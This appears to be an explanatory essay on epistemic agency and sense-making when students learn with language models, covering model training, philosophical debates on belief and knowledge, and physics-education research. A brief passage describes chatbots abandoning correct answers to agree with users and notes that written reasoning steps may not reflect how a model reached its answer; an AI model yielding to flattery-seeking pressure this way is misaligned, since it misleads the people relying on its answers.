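# What People and Language Models Each Contribute to Learning: Epistemic Agency, Meaning and Judgement

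## What language models do and what learning requires

Language models are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They take in text and produce more of it, such as explanations, summaries, computer code and essays. Most students now use them for some of their academic work, so teachers and researchers have had to ask which parts of learning a model can take over and which only the learner can do. Philosophers also ask the older question of whether a machine understands words just because it uses them well.

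Suppose a first-year history student has to write an essay on whether the Black Death improved the lives of the people who survived it. She pastes the question into a chatbot and asks for three possible arguments. She picks the one about wages, which rose in England after the plague made labour scarce, and asks for a draft, which arrives in under a minute. She cuts a paragraph on Italian painting that her tutor would call a digression, asks for something on women's work, checks two of the references and rewrites the opening. Her tutor gives the essay a good mark.

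The model proposed the argument and wrote most of the sentences. The student chose the argument from a list she had not drawn up, decided that the women belonged in the essay and the painting did not, and put her name to the result. It is harder to say who worked out why scarce labour pushes wages up. The essay's explanation is correct, but she may have followed it or only noticed that it read well.

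One common answer gives people and AI different kinds of work. In *Integrating Generative AI into LMS*, a paper on the software schools use to run courses, Zhu, Magee and Mischler (2025) describe people as "sense-makers, intentional agents, and ethical decision-makers". People build explanations of what puzzles them, pursue their own goals and judge what matters in a particular case. For Zhu, Magee and Mischler, these capacities are the foundation of epistemic agency, the ability to decide what is worth knowing and to refine one's understanding of it. They consider AI suited to recognising patterns, retrieving information and producing fluent text, but write that it "lacks intentionality, personal goals, and a grasp of meaning", adding "at least for now". (Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. It does not mean doing things on purpose.)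 On this view, the model should summarise, organise and suggest, while the person steers and evaluates.

Zhu and colleagues state this view clearly but hardly argue for it. Much of their white paper describes the product of CheckIT Learning, an education company that one of them works for. The view is still common. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly separates statistical pattern completion from human evaluation and accountability. Some writers don't fix in advance what people and models each do. *Generative AI User Experience* (2026) treats roles such as generator, critic and verifier as open to renegotiation during the work.

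The division-of-labour claim combines several statements that need separate support. Hardly anyone disputes that people can make sense of things and set goals, though a particular student may not always do so. Anyone who has used a chatbot knows that it writes fluently. The claim that models neither have goals nor grasp meaning is contested, and much of the case for it starts from how developers build them. The practical advice could be wrong even if the other statements are true, because a student who hands over the summarising may lose the practice she needs to become a good judge of summaries.

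### How a model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function loosely inspired by the brain. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training, rather than on rules written by hand. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer" in *Agentic Large Language Models*. A typical tokeniser keeps the common words whole and splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Splitting words this way lets a model with a fixed vocabulary represent names that never occurred in its training.

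Given a run of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

The bar means "given". After "To be or not to", the model might give its highest probability to "be" (example from Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

The oldest way to get such a number is to count. Suppose the only text is the line "to be or not to be". The word "to" occurs twice and "be" follows it both times, so the estimated probability of "be" after "to" is 2/2, or 1. Because this method looks back only one word, it would also predict "be" after "she walked to". Looking further back helps only somewhat, because most possible long sequences of words never occur in any collection of text, so their count is zero.

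A modern model computes the probabilities from the whole preceding passage. Its usual design, the transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer using information from other relevant tokens. The mechanism that brings in this information, called attention, lets the model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different essays.

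The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers run the network over a huge collection of text, often trillions of words, and at each position compare its prediction with the token that actually follows. They then nudge the weights so as to raise

$$\sum_i \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

which amounts to shrinking a penalty of −log P at each token. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Out of it comes a base model, which continues text plausibly and does little else reliably. Given the essay question on the Black Death, it might well continue with a second essay question, as an exam paper would.

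Posttraining teaches the base model to answer requests. Developers train it on example requests paired with good responses, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, each answer gets a score, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, a checking program can supply the score instead. The method that van Duijn and colleagues describe samples several answers to one problem, has the checker mark each right or wrong, and adjusts the model according to how the answers compare. Unlike pretraining, which rewards agreement with existing text, training with a checker can give full marks to a proof or program that nobody has written before.

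Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that didn't write out steps answered "a sugar cube" and gave a cheerful justification. A model that did tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Writing out the steps improves results, but the steps may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether the written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

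Finally, a model can run as an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that calls the model, carries out the actions it proposes (such as a web search) and feeds the results back in. This repeats until the task is complete. With an agent, the history student could have typed one instruction and come back to a file containing the articles it had found, a draft of the essay and a checked list of references.

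### What the training objective leaves out

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token. They object that posttraining optimises the network for other things, such as answers that people prefer. They add that the learning objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, does not completely describe what the trained system does.

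That confusion would be a mistake even about a base model with no posttraining. The word counter and the transformer both assign probabilities to the next word. The counter does this with a table of counts, but we have to examine the transformer's internal states to learn what it uses. For example, the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal states, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. So the network had been keeping track of singular and plural and using that information, which "It predicts the next token" leaves out, although it is true.

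Grzankowski and colleagues, whom Millière and Buckner cite, compare the training of language models with natural selection. Selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, but knowing this doesn't explain how the eye works, including what the lens does.

Exposing the fallacy removes one quick argument that models do not reason or understand, but it does not show that they do. Millière and Buckner accept that the objective and the training data plausibly limit what a model can learn. They also take seriously the sceptical view that models do well close to their training examples and badly far from them. For example, a model may produce plausible chess moves because it trained on thousands of game records. To settle such cases, researchers need to test models on new problems, use careful controls and examine the models' internal mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues say that models draw on statistical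 associations in their training data, which tells us where a model's abilities come from but not what those abilities are.

### Finished work and lasting learning

By late 2026 the leading models match or exceed people on many tests of graduate-level science, programming and professional knowledge. Reasoning systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 and have gone well beyond that since. An undergraduate essay is less demanding, but not all students expect AI to do well at it. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025, and about 42% thought AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject. In the arts and humanities, 25% thought so.

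Despite such doubts, 94% of students in the same poll had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The most common uses look like help with studying: 61% had used AI to explain concepts, 49% to summarise articles, and 39% to structure their thoughts. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into their work. Only 12% had put AI text in directly, but that was up from 8% a year earlier and 3% the year before that. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) reports widespread use among younger students too: in a survey of 1,200 people aged 12 to 19, three-quarters of those who had used AI had used it for homework or learning.

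Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) found in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* that 92% of the Dartmouth College undergraduates they surveyed agreed that using AI harms writing skills. In PISA 2025, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, daily chatbot use was associated with lower science scores (El Mostrador, *Conclusiones PISA 2025*, 2026). However, pupils who used AI once or twice a week performed about as well as non-users (Hong, *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, 2026). The OECD warns that the association between daily use and lower scores does not establish a cause. Pupils who are already struggling may use chatbots more often.

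A finished essay is now weaker evidence of learning, because students can use a language model to write one without learning much. In *Agentivism*, Yan and Gašević (2026) distinguish "assisted performance", completing a task with AI support, from "durable human capability", what the learner can later explain, adapt or apply to a new problem with less of that support. Teachers used to infer capability from performance with some confidence, because writing a decent essay took most of the abilities it was supposed to show. Students could always copy from a friend, but models have made it easy and common to submit work they didn't do themselves. Yan and Gašević cite writing studies in which students using AI produced stronger essays without gaining corresponding knowledge, but also tutoring systems whose benefits carried over to new problems. The outcome therefore seems to depend on how the student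 and the model share the work.

Their theory holds that to learn, a student has to choose what to hand over, check what comes back, and then rebuild it by working out why the answer is right and when it would be wrong. They present this as a proposal and offer its predictions for others to test. It identifies what is missing from the story of the history student, who chose what to hand over and did a little checking but may not have rebuilt anything. Her essay would be the same either way, but her tutor could find out in five minutes by asking her, with the laptop shut, what should have happened to rents after the plague. If she understands why scarce labour raises wages, she can work out that land should become cheaper to rent when there are too few people to farm it. If she has only approved a well-written paragraph, she will probably be stuck.

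The division of labour that Zhu and colleagues propose gives a reason to test the student without a model, even if she will have one at hand for the rest of her life. They leave it to the person to judge whether the model's reasoning holds up, and a student who cannot say why wages rose has very little to judge it with. But Yan and Gašević ask for reduced support, which need not mean none, and in some courses working well with a model is itself the skill to be learned. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities set AI-free assessments alongside others that expect AI use.

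## Epistemic agency: taking responsibility for what one believes

When the tutor asks the history student about rents after the plague, he wants to know whether she holds the view in her essay or only handed it in. He is looking for epistemic agency ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"), which means taking an active and answerable part in forming, checking and revising what one believes. A person is active if she looks for evidence, weighs it and changes her mind when it goes against her view. She is answerable if other people can fairly ask for her reasons and criticise her when the reasons are bad.

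### Definitions from philosophy and the classroom

Olson (2015), in *A Case for Epistemic Agency*, defines epistemic agency as control over one's belief-forming habits rather than over individual beliefs. His example is Campbell, who wants to be able to talk about scotch with people who know it well. He cannot simply decide to believe that a whisky comes from a particular region, but he can read tasting notes, learn the vocabulary and pay attention while he drinks. Eventually he forms much more precise beliefs about age, region and cask. Each step is an ordinary action, but Olson calls the agency epistemic because its goal is to form better beliefs.

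Catherine Elgin, a philosopher of education at Harvard, gives other people a larger role in epistemic agency. In *Epistemic Ecology*, she describes people who seek knowledge as agents who accept a view partly in order to improve on it. According to the New Books Network page on the book, she thinks people learn to correct themselves by their community's shared standards and then contribute to those standards. Ernest Sosa is more interested in reflection. *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning* reports that he distinguishes instinctive "animal knowledge", such as seeing that it is raining, from knowledge that a person has reflected on, which he finds "more admirable".

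Education researchers tend to ask who runs the inquiry. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter developed knowledge building, an approach in which a class works on improving its own ideas, much as a research group does. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* reports that, in that literature, students have agency when they take responsibility for the goals of the inquiry and influence how the ideas develop. Crina Damşa and colleagues used the phrase "shared epistemic agency" for groups of students who create knowledge together. David Stroupe, who studies science classrooms, looks at whether students take on, or teachers give them, responsibility for shaping what the class knows and how it works. On his account, a bright and willing student can lack agency because the teacher leaves students nothing to decide.

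Definitions written with chatbots in mind put more weight on responsibility. *Epistemic Agency and Academic Writing in the Age of genAI* (Schnatz, 2026) divides a writer's agency into making decisions, taking a position, evaluating claims and justifying them. *Epistemic authority and generative AI in learning spaces* (Jose, Cleetus and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the learner's power to "question, warrant, and claim to know responsibly".

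These writers disagree about whether agency belongs to a person or a group, and about how much reflection it takes. But they all expect the agent to influence how a view is formed, and most also expect her to be able to defend it. None requires her to work alone or choose her beliefs at will.

A student's own impression is a poor guide to whether she meets this standard. In *What does it mean for students to use AI*, Carrigan takes seriously whether students feel they are learning actively when they use AI, but adds that they cannot judge for themselves whether the feeling matches real agency. The history student may well have felt active while cutting the paragraph on painting.

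### Copying, trusting, calculating and rewriting

Suppose a student copies "x = 5" from a friend as the solution to 3x + 5 = 20. The answer is correct and she may sincerely believe it, but she cannot say why it is correct. She chose only whom to copy, and would have written 6 if her friend had.

Now suppose she believes, on her teacher's word, that the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people. She did not work this out herself either. If that ruled out agency, hardly anyone would have much of it, because nobody today can count the dead of the fourteenth century for themselves. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that people have never produced knowledge in isolation. Even simple inquiries depend on testimony, instruments, archives and communities that can correct mistakes.

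A student who accepts a death toll from her history teacher can still be careful or careless about whom she trusts. If she knows that the teacher has studied the period, and she would ask a question if the textbook gave a very different figure, she has some control over what she believes. She has much less if she believes whatever anyone says from the front of a classroom. Copying the solution to an equation is different because the exercise asked her to solve for x, so handing in an answer implies that she did. Repeating the death toll implies only that she got it from a good source.

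A calculator does the arithmetic, but the student still chooses the operation, and she can check the answer if she knows roughly what it should be. Suppose she wants 23% of 1,840 but types 2.3 instead of 0.23 and gets 4,232. If she knows that a quarter of 1,840 is 460, she sees at once that something has gone wrong. *The calculator analogy* argues that language models are different because they make it easier to skip the inquiry, drafting and revision that students are supposed to practise. A model will choose the operation for her and write the explanation too.

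The student who checks and rewrites a model's argument seems to have the most agency. Suppose the model writes that women's wages rose everywhere after the plague. She looks up the source, finds that it covers only a few English manors, and narrows the claim. She can now explain and defend the change she made. Alfano goes further and argues that evaluating a model's output stimulates learning whether or not the output is accurate.

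The amount a student rewrites is weak evidence of epistemic agency. *Rethinking Giftedness* compares two students. One writes dozens of prompts and revises heavily, but accepts the model's framing of the problem and its evidence. The other uses the model briefly, checks its claims elsewhere and rejects those that fail. The second student has more agency, though someone judging by a keystroke log would conclude the opposite. To tell them apart, a teacher has to ask who decided what the problem was, what counted as evidence and when to stop.

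### Whether people control what they believe

Some philosophers think the whole notion is a mistake. Nobody can believe at will that it is Tuesday when it is obviously Friday, even for a large reward. Hilary Kornblith builds an argument on this lack of control, which Olson sets out roughly as follows:

1. Reflection and deliberation give us epistemic agency only if they put the resulting beliefs under our direct control.
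2. At the level where beliefs actually form, a belief we have reflected on arises in the same way as any other.
3. We have no control at that level.
4. So reflection and deliberation do not give us epistemic agency.

Kornblith compares a believer to an airport guard with a metal-detecting wand. The guard decides where to point it, but doesn't control whether it beeps. Similarly, we can decide which evidence to look at, but our minds respond to it mechanically.

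Olson accepts that belief forms mechanically but rejects the demand for direct control. He points out that some guards are better than others because they have learned where and how to move the wand, and that we give them credit for what they find. He also compares belief with heart rate. Nobody can will their heart to beat 72 times a minute, but a person can lower her resting rate over some months by taking up jogging. Hair growth would suit Kornblith's view better, since nothing we ordinarily do makes hair grow faster.

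Kornblith could reply that pointing a wand, opening a book and looking up a source are ordinary actions, just as jogging is, so they may show only that people act and that their beliefs change afterwards. Olson more or less concedes this, since he is content for epistemic agency to be ordinary agency with an epistemic goal. The two then disagree about little more than the name. The concession makes no difference to a teacher, because students can still learn to check a reference.

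Setiya (2013), in *Epistemic agency*, reaches a similarly modest view by a different argument. He grants that we believe things for reasons and that our beliefs change, but finds no further sense in which we are active in judging, inferring or believing. Jacobs explains in *Husserl on Epistemic Agency* that, for Setiya, a belief is a state, and being in a state is not doing something. Matthew Boyle, whom Jacobs also discusses, replies that we criticize the believer when her grounds are poor, which he thinks we would hardly do if the belief had merely happened to her.

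Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, objects that some states, such as sitting in a chair or holding a glass of wine, do involve agency, though others, such as being tall, do not. Sceptics argue that responsibility for beliefs requires agency, that we have no such agency, and so that we are not responsible. Simion thinks we have far better evidence that people are responsible for their beliefs, since we criticise one another's beliefs all the time and expect a defence, so she concludes that we do have agency. Her argument depends on responsibility requiring agency, which *Epistemic responsibility without epistemic agency* denies. It argues that we can be responsible for beliefs because they fall under norms, without being agents in forming them.

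Even if people can improve how they form beliefs, they may not be able to fix their worst habits. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, whose objection Olson also reports, points to biases such as overrating one's own objectivity. A person who overrates her objectivity will probably overrate her success in correcting for it. This seems right, but it mainly counts against self-improvement without help. Elgin's agents use other people's standards to catch what they would otherwise miss, and a student has tutors and classmates for the same purpose.

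So the sceptics have a good case against control over single beliefs, but a much weaker one against control over inquiry and revision. The second kind of control is enough for education. On Simion's view, agency requires only an unobstructed capacity to respond to evidence. Simion describes George, who has this capacity but ignores evidence whenever a woman is speaking. His belief is still his own, even though it is a bad exercise of his agency. A student who pastes in a model's paragraph unread also has this capacity, and her tutor can reasonably blame her for not using it.

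### The Toronto argument that model outputs are not knowledge

A language model will often change its answer to reflect a new document that a user gives it, so it might have some agency if agency meant only responding to evidence. Woodruff and Hewitt (2026), of the University of Toronto, set a higher standard in *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*. They object to the common habit of treating fluent output as authoritative knowledge, and argue that model outputs fall short of knowledge because they lack "reflective regulation, resistance to revision, and normative commitment".

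Woodruff and Hewitt draw on three thinkers whose ideas closely fit these conditions. One is the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who divides the mind into an autonomous part, which answers quickly and automatically, an algorithmic part, which calculates deliberately, and a reflective part, which decides when calculation is needed. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. The autonomous part answers that the price is back where it started. The algorithmic part can work out that 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the price is 4% lower, but only if the reflective part decides the quick answer needs checking. Woodruff and Hewitt credit models with strong autonomous and algorithmic abilities, including recognizing patterns and developing hypotheses, but say that reflective control remains distinctly human.

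The nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described inquiry as moving from doubt to settled belief. On his view, a belief is a habit that guides action, and only real doubt, prompted for example by a surprising observation, unsettles it. This is the most natural way to understand "resistance to revision", which would otherwise sound like a vice. It means that a knower keeps her beliefs unless she has a reason to change them.

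In the 1950s, Wilfrid Sellars held that when we say someone knows something, we place her in a "space of reasons", where people justify what they say and ask others to do the same. Anyone who claims to know something takes on a commitment. If the history student says that rents fell, she owes her tutor a reason, and a correction if she turns out to be wrong.

The argument, then, runs like this:

1. A claim is knowledge only if whoever makes it regulates their own thinking, gives up the claim only for good reason, and takes on a commitment to defend it.
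2. Language models do none of these things.
3. So what a language model produces is not knowledge.

The first step's requirement is stricter than many philosophers would accept. Sosa counts what he calls animal knowledge as knowledge even though the knower has not reflected on it. A four-year-old who sees a dog in the garden, for example, knows it is there. Other philosophers, like Woodruff and Hewitt, do insist that all knowledge must pass some test of reflection, but a reader who sides with Sosa can reject the argument at this step. The second step depends on what models do, and some of its three parts are better supported than others.

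**Reflective regulation.** *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) supports Woodruff and Hewitt on this point. It describes generation as a process that "monitors no internal epistemic distinctions at all", so a model can be unstable while sounding confident. When a model runs as an agent, small uncertainties can build up over many steps without the user seeing them.

"At all" seems too strong for current reasoning models. The model that solved the coffee-bean riddle dropped its first guesses because they did not fit. It at least imitated, with some success, how the reflective mind rejects a first answer, even if the written steps are not a reliable record of how the model reached its solution. *Reflection-Bench* (2024), a set of tests adapted from cognitive psychology, found both emerging abilities and limitations in the epistemic agency of models that are now several generations old.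 A fairer criticism of models in 2026 is that their self-checking is unreliable and hard for users to verify. People's self-checking has similar faults, but a tutor who has taught a student for a year has some idea of when to trust the student's.

Many users have told a chatbot that its correct answer was wrong and received an apology and a new, incorrect answer. Training on people's preferences can encourage this, because people tend to like being agreed with. A knower in Peirce's sense would want a reason before changing the answer.

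Besides changing its answers for the wrong reasons, a model sometimes fails to change them when it should. Its weights stay fixed during a conversation, so a mistake that a user corrects on Monday may recur on Tuesday unless the system has saved a note. Developers can test for these faults and train against them. For instance, a model trained with a program that checks proofs is rewarded for a correct proof, regardless of what a user would prefer to hear. This part of the argument therefore describes a fault in particular models and may not apply to later ones.

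**Normative commitment** is the most secure of the three. A model can give reasons for a claim and withdraw it when someone refutes it, so it can make many of the right moves in Sellars's space of reasons. But it is hard to see how it is obliged to anyone to make them. If the student misleads her tutor, he can trust her less next time, ask her to put it right and expect her to care. A user can send a chatbot an angry message, but only the developer, the school that supplied the system and the student who used it can be held to account. As Schnatz writes, generative AI takes part in formulating and evaluating claims without bearing responsibility for them.

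Even if a model lacks reflective regulation and commitments, people may still gain knowledge from it. A printed railway timetable has neither, and a passenger can still learn from it when her train leaves. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) accommodates both points by combining two traditions in the theory of knowledge. In one, what matters is whether a belief comes from a reliable source, and in the other, whether the believer has access to good reasons for it. A model may therefore pass on reliable information and still lack the reflective justification that people can supply for one another. Woodruff and Hewitt are right to warn against treating fluent text as an authority. Models' lack of commitments and the fact that they make mistakes are enough to justify that warning, which would still hold if models became much better at checking themselves.

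Citing Peirce to reserve reflection for people is also slightly awkward. *Beyond Epistemia* notes that in 1868 he rejected the idea that we can look directly into our own minds. He thought that we infer what goes on inside us from outward facts, and that all thinking needs signs, such as words or diagrams. The paper insists that this does not make a living person equivalent to a language model. Still, his view makes it harder to describe human reflection as a private inner power that a system working with signs must obviously lack.

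### The Knowledge-Building Partner

Woodruff and Hewitt base a division of labour and a design on the difference they see between people and models. The design, called a Knowledge-Building Partner, is an AI system that supports inquiry "without claiming epistemic authority". They set requirements for the prompts people write, the system around the model, and the model itself. They would assess whether people using it exercise agency by combining explainable AI methods, which show how a model arrived at its output, with analysis of the conversation and measures of rational thinking.

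For the history student, such a partner might offer the argument about wages as a conjecture, ask her what evidence would count against it, and leave her to write the draft. *The calculator analogy* suggests similar features, such as a question from the model ("How confident are you really in my answer?") or a study mode that gives hints and partial solutions instead of a finished response. These features can prompt a student to reflect but can't make her do it, since she can answer "very" and carry on.

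The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the claim that reflective control is distinctly human. Woodruff and Hewitt treat models' limitations as design challenges and include the model itself among the things to redesign. *The Missing Knowledge Layer* similarly calls for adding a layer to govern how a model reasons, without a new architecture. If such work succeeds, some reflective control will pass to the model, and the division of labour will have to rest on answerability alone.

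### Whether agency can be shared with a model

Other writers think this division is too neat. In *Strengthening Human Epistemic Agency in the Symbiotic Learning Partnership*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe epistemic agency as something people and generative AI share. They argue that much depends on the learner's epistemic stance, which is roughly how she regards knowledge and where it comes from. They expect learners with adaptive stances to get more out of AI, and they argue that regular use can in turn reshape how learners' thinking about knowledge develops. The article is conceptual, so these are predictions rather than results. The first seems plausible, though, because a student who thinks history consists of fixed facts will probably accept the model's first answer, while one who expects historians to disagree has a reason to ask for a second.

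*Learning with machines* (2026) proposes an Epistemic Entanglement Framework, which holds that older theories of learning too readily assume that only people reason and build meaning. Its central term is "epistemic co-agency", but the definition describes something the learner does. She challenges the assumptions in the model's output, brings out its contradictions and asserts her "epistemic sovereignty". Sovereignty is not usually shared, so the word fits poorly with "co-agency". The definition is sensible as a description of good study habits, and Woodruff and Hewitt could accept nearly all of it.

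The most detailed proposal is Xiaoming Zhai's Human–AI Epistemic Partnership Theory, in *Generative AI User Experience*. On this theory, a partnership exists when a person and an AI system work on claims or explanations together, divide up roles, and produce a result that has consequences for authorship and responsibility. The user then negotiates three "contracts", or unwritten expectations. The epistemic contract covers what to trust, the agency contract covers who does the thinking, and the accountability contract covers who gets the credit and the blame. Users adjust all three as they work. For example, a student who catches a false reference will probably check the next one, but she may stop checking after ten correct ones.

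Zhai applies the theory to a system in which three or four trainee teachers study with an AI speaker. The group uses the jigsaw method, where each member learns one part of a topic and explains it to the others, and the speaker takes a turn too. The trainees rated the speaker accurate and reliable, which was reasonable because it drew on selected textbook material. Zhai warns that trusting it so easily may lead them to stop evaluating what it tells them.

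There is evidence that some people work with AI in this way. Yang and Ma (2025), in *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction*, interviewed 31 academics and found five kinds of relationship with AI, including instrumental reliance, contingent delegation and "co-agency collaboration". Lin (2025) reports in *Cognitio Emergens* that researchers described AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as an epistemic partner. These accounts are evidence of how people experience the work, but they cannot establish that the system is an agent.

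In the sense that Damşa and colleagues had in mind for student groups, agency is shared among people who can hold one another to what they say. If a trainee in the jigsaw group explains a theory wrongly, the others can ask why she thought so, and she may have to apologise, reread the chapter and explain it again next week. Her standing in the group may suffer, but she can repair it. If the speaker gets the theory wrong, the others can question it and perhaps get a better answer, but it has no standing to repair, and the instructor or whoever chose its material has to put things right. The speaker contributes to the group's work, but it does not share agency in this sense because it is not answerable to the group.

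A defender of shared agency could rightly reply that a group can be answerable even if some of its parts are not. A laboratory answers for its findings, for example, although its microscope does not. But nobody says that the microscope shares the laboratory's agency. A language model falls somewhere between the microscope and a colleague, because it produces claims, reasons and replies to objections. Models already share agency if that means influencing what a group comes to believe through reasons, but today's models do not if it also means being answerable. This does not rule out an answerable artificial system, though someone would have to explain what holding it to account would involve.

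The word "partnership" can hide the fact that only the writer can be held responsible for an essay, even though a model may have done most of the reasoning. Schnatz accepts that the boundary between the writer's contribution and the model's is often blurred in practice, but still requires that responsibility remain traceable to the human writer. The history student could meet that requirement by noting, as she works, which of the model's claims she accepted and why. She would then have to write down a reason for accepting the claim about wages, and "it read well" would seem a weak one.

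## Sense-making: working out why something is so

The student would have a better reason to accept the claim about wages if they could see why it should be true. If a third of the workers have died and the fields still need ploughing, landowners have to compete for the workers who are left, and higher pay is an obvious way to do it. Working this out, instead of just reading it and agreeing, is an example of sense-making.

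"Sense-making" has two meanings. Science educators use it for building an explanation that closes a gap or conflict in what one knows, as a student might when puzzling over medieval wages. Enactive philosophers, who think that minds grow out of the activity of living bodies, use it for the way a living thing finds its surroundings good or bad for it, because it has to keep itself alive. In this sense, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is making sense of it. Whether it is true that people are sense-makers and models are not depends on which meaning is used.

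### Closing a gap in what one knows

Tor Ole Odden and Rosemary Russ proposed the educators' definition in *Defining sensemaking* (2018), and later studies of physics teaching have adopted it. Researchers had used "sense-making" to mean an attitude to learning, a mental process or a way of talking things through with other people. Odden and Russ covered all three by defining it as building or revising an explanation "to resolve a gap or inconsistency in one's understanding".

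Glessmer points out in a blog post on the article that sense-making is narrower than it sounds. Memorising the order of the planets is learning, but it doesn't close a gap in understanding. A teacher who explains photosynthesis for the twentieth time isn't making sense of it either, because she already understands it.

*How computation can facilitate sensemaking about physics* (2018) breaks sense-making into steps. The learner realises that something is missing or contradictory, proposes ideas and tries to connect them to what she knows, and checks that they don't lead to new contradictions. *Sensemaking and Scientific Modeling* (2022) adds an earlier stage in which she recalls what she already knows about the subject, which she needs to do before she can notice that a new fact contradicts it.

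Suppose a student believes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun. It's a reasonable guess, since moving closer to a fire makes you warmer. Then she hears that Christmas falls in midsummer in Australia, which her explanation can't account for.

This fact contradicts her explanation. England and Australia are on the same planet, so they are near the sun at the same time, and by her explanation they should have summer together. But she can know the fact and believe the explanation for years without comparing them. *Generativism* (Li and Zheng, 2026) cites research by Rozenblit and Keil on the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they can explain more than they can.

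Once she notices the conflict, she needs a new idea. She remembers that the globe in her classroom leans to one side, and suggests that the lean brings the northern half of the Earth closer to the sun in June. This accounts for Australia and lets her keep her theory about distance, but it fails when she checks the numbers. The Earth is about 13,000 km across and 150 million km from the sun, so the lean can bring one half less than 0.01 per cent closer. The whole planet is also about 5 million km closer to the sun in January than in July, so if distance caused the seasons, January would be warm in England.

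The explanation that survives is about angles and the length of the day. The Earth's axis leans by about 23.4 degrees and keeps pointing the same way as the planet goes round the sun, so the northern half leans towards the sun in June and away from it in December. In London the midday sun stands about 62 degrees above the horizon in late June and only 15 degrees in late December. Low sunlight spreads over more ground. Leaving out the effect of the air, the energy reaching a flat patch of ground depends on the sine of the sun's height, and

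$$\frac{\sin 62^\circ}{\sin 15^\circ} \approx \frac{0.88}{0.26} \approx 3.4$$

At noon in June, each square metre gets more than three times as much energy as in December, and the day is about twice as long. Australia gets its stronger sunlight and longer days in December.

A language model can supply nearly all of this. It can tell the student about Australia, point out the conflict if she types in her theory, suggest that the Earth's axis leans, do the trigonometry and warn her about the tempting mistake. But she won't change her mind about the seasons unless she sees that the new fact contradicts her theory and gives the theory up. She could memorise "the axis leans" for the exam and still think that the lean works by bringing England closer to the Sun.

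A teacher can check whether a student understands why there are seasons by asking what would happen if Earth's axis were upright. A student who understands the explanation can work out that the seasons would almost disappear, while one who still thinks they depend on Earth's distance from the sun will probably say that they would stay the same.

Odden (2020), in *What does it mean to "make sense" of physics?*, takes a similar case from the computer scientist Seymour Papert. A student tells his teacher that a spinning gyroscope ought to fall over, and the teacher writes down an equation proving that it stays up. The student already knew that and wanted to know why he had expected it to fall, which Papert compares to finding a bug in a program. Odden recommends analogies, chains of cause and effect, and looking at the same problem from several angles. For instance, he gives four explanations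 of why the voltage across an isolated, charged capacitor rises when you pull its plates apart. One is a formula, and another pictures the charges as a hill and a pit that overlap less as they separate. Different students will find different explanations helpful.

Models are well suited to this kind of help because they can produce a fifth explanation when four have failed. Li and Zheng warn that AI output usually arrives already organised, which encourages learners to keep it as it is instead of reorganising it. Odden says of the student's own part in the work that "No one else can do it for them". He wrote this about human teachers, but it is just as true of textbooks and classmates. His point implies that a model can't make sense of the seasons for the student, but leaves open whether a model can make sense of them at all.

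### Whether models notice gaps

*Student and AI responses to physics problems* (Sirnoorkar, Zollman and colleagues, 2024) looked for the steps of sense-making in both people and a model. The researchers had recordings of 16 introductory physics students thinking aloud about a fairground ride in which a spinning drum holds riders against its wall while the floor drops away. The students had to say whether anyone weighing between 25 and 160 kg would slide down. The researchers then gave ChatGPT-3.5 the same problem 16 times.

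Half of the students noticed an inconsistency in their own understanding, but none of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of this. Sirnoorkar and colleagues judged all of its answers wrong, although they all connected ideas and looked coherent. One student, whom the researchers call Joshua, realised that he could not account for the forces on the rider, tried several ideas and gave up. They still credit him with sense-making, because they hold that a person can make sense of something without getting it right. They conclude that the AI answers reflected "how physics is talked about" and the students' answers "how physics is practiced".

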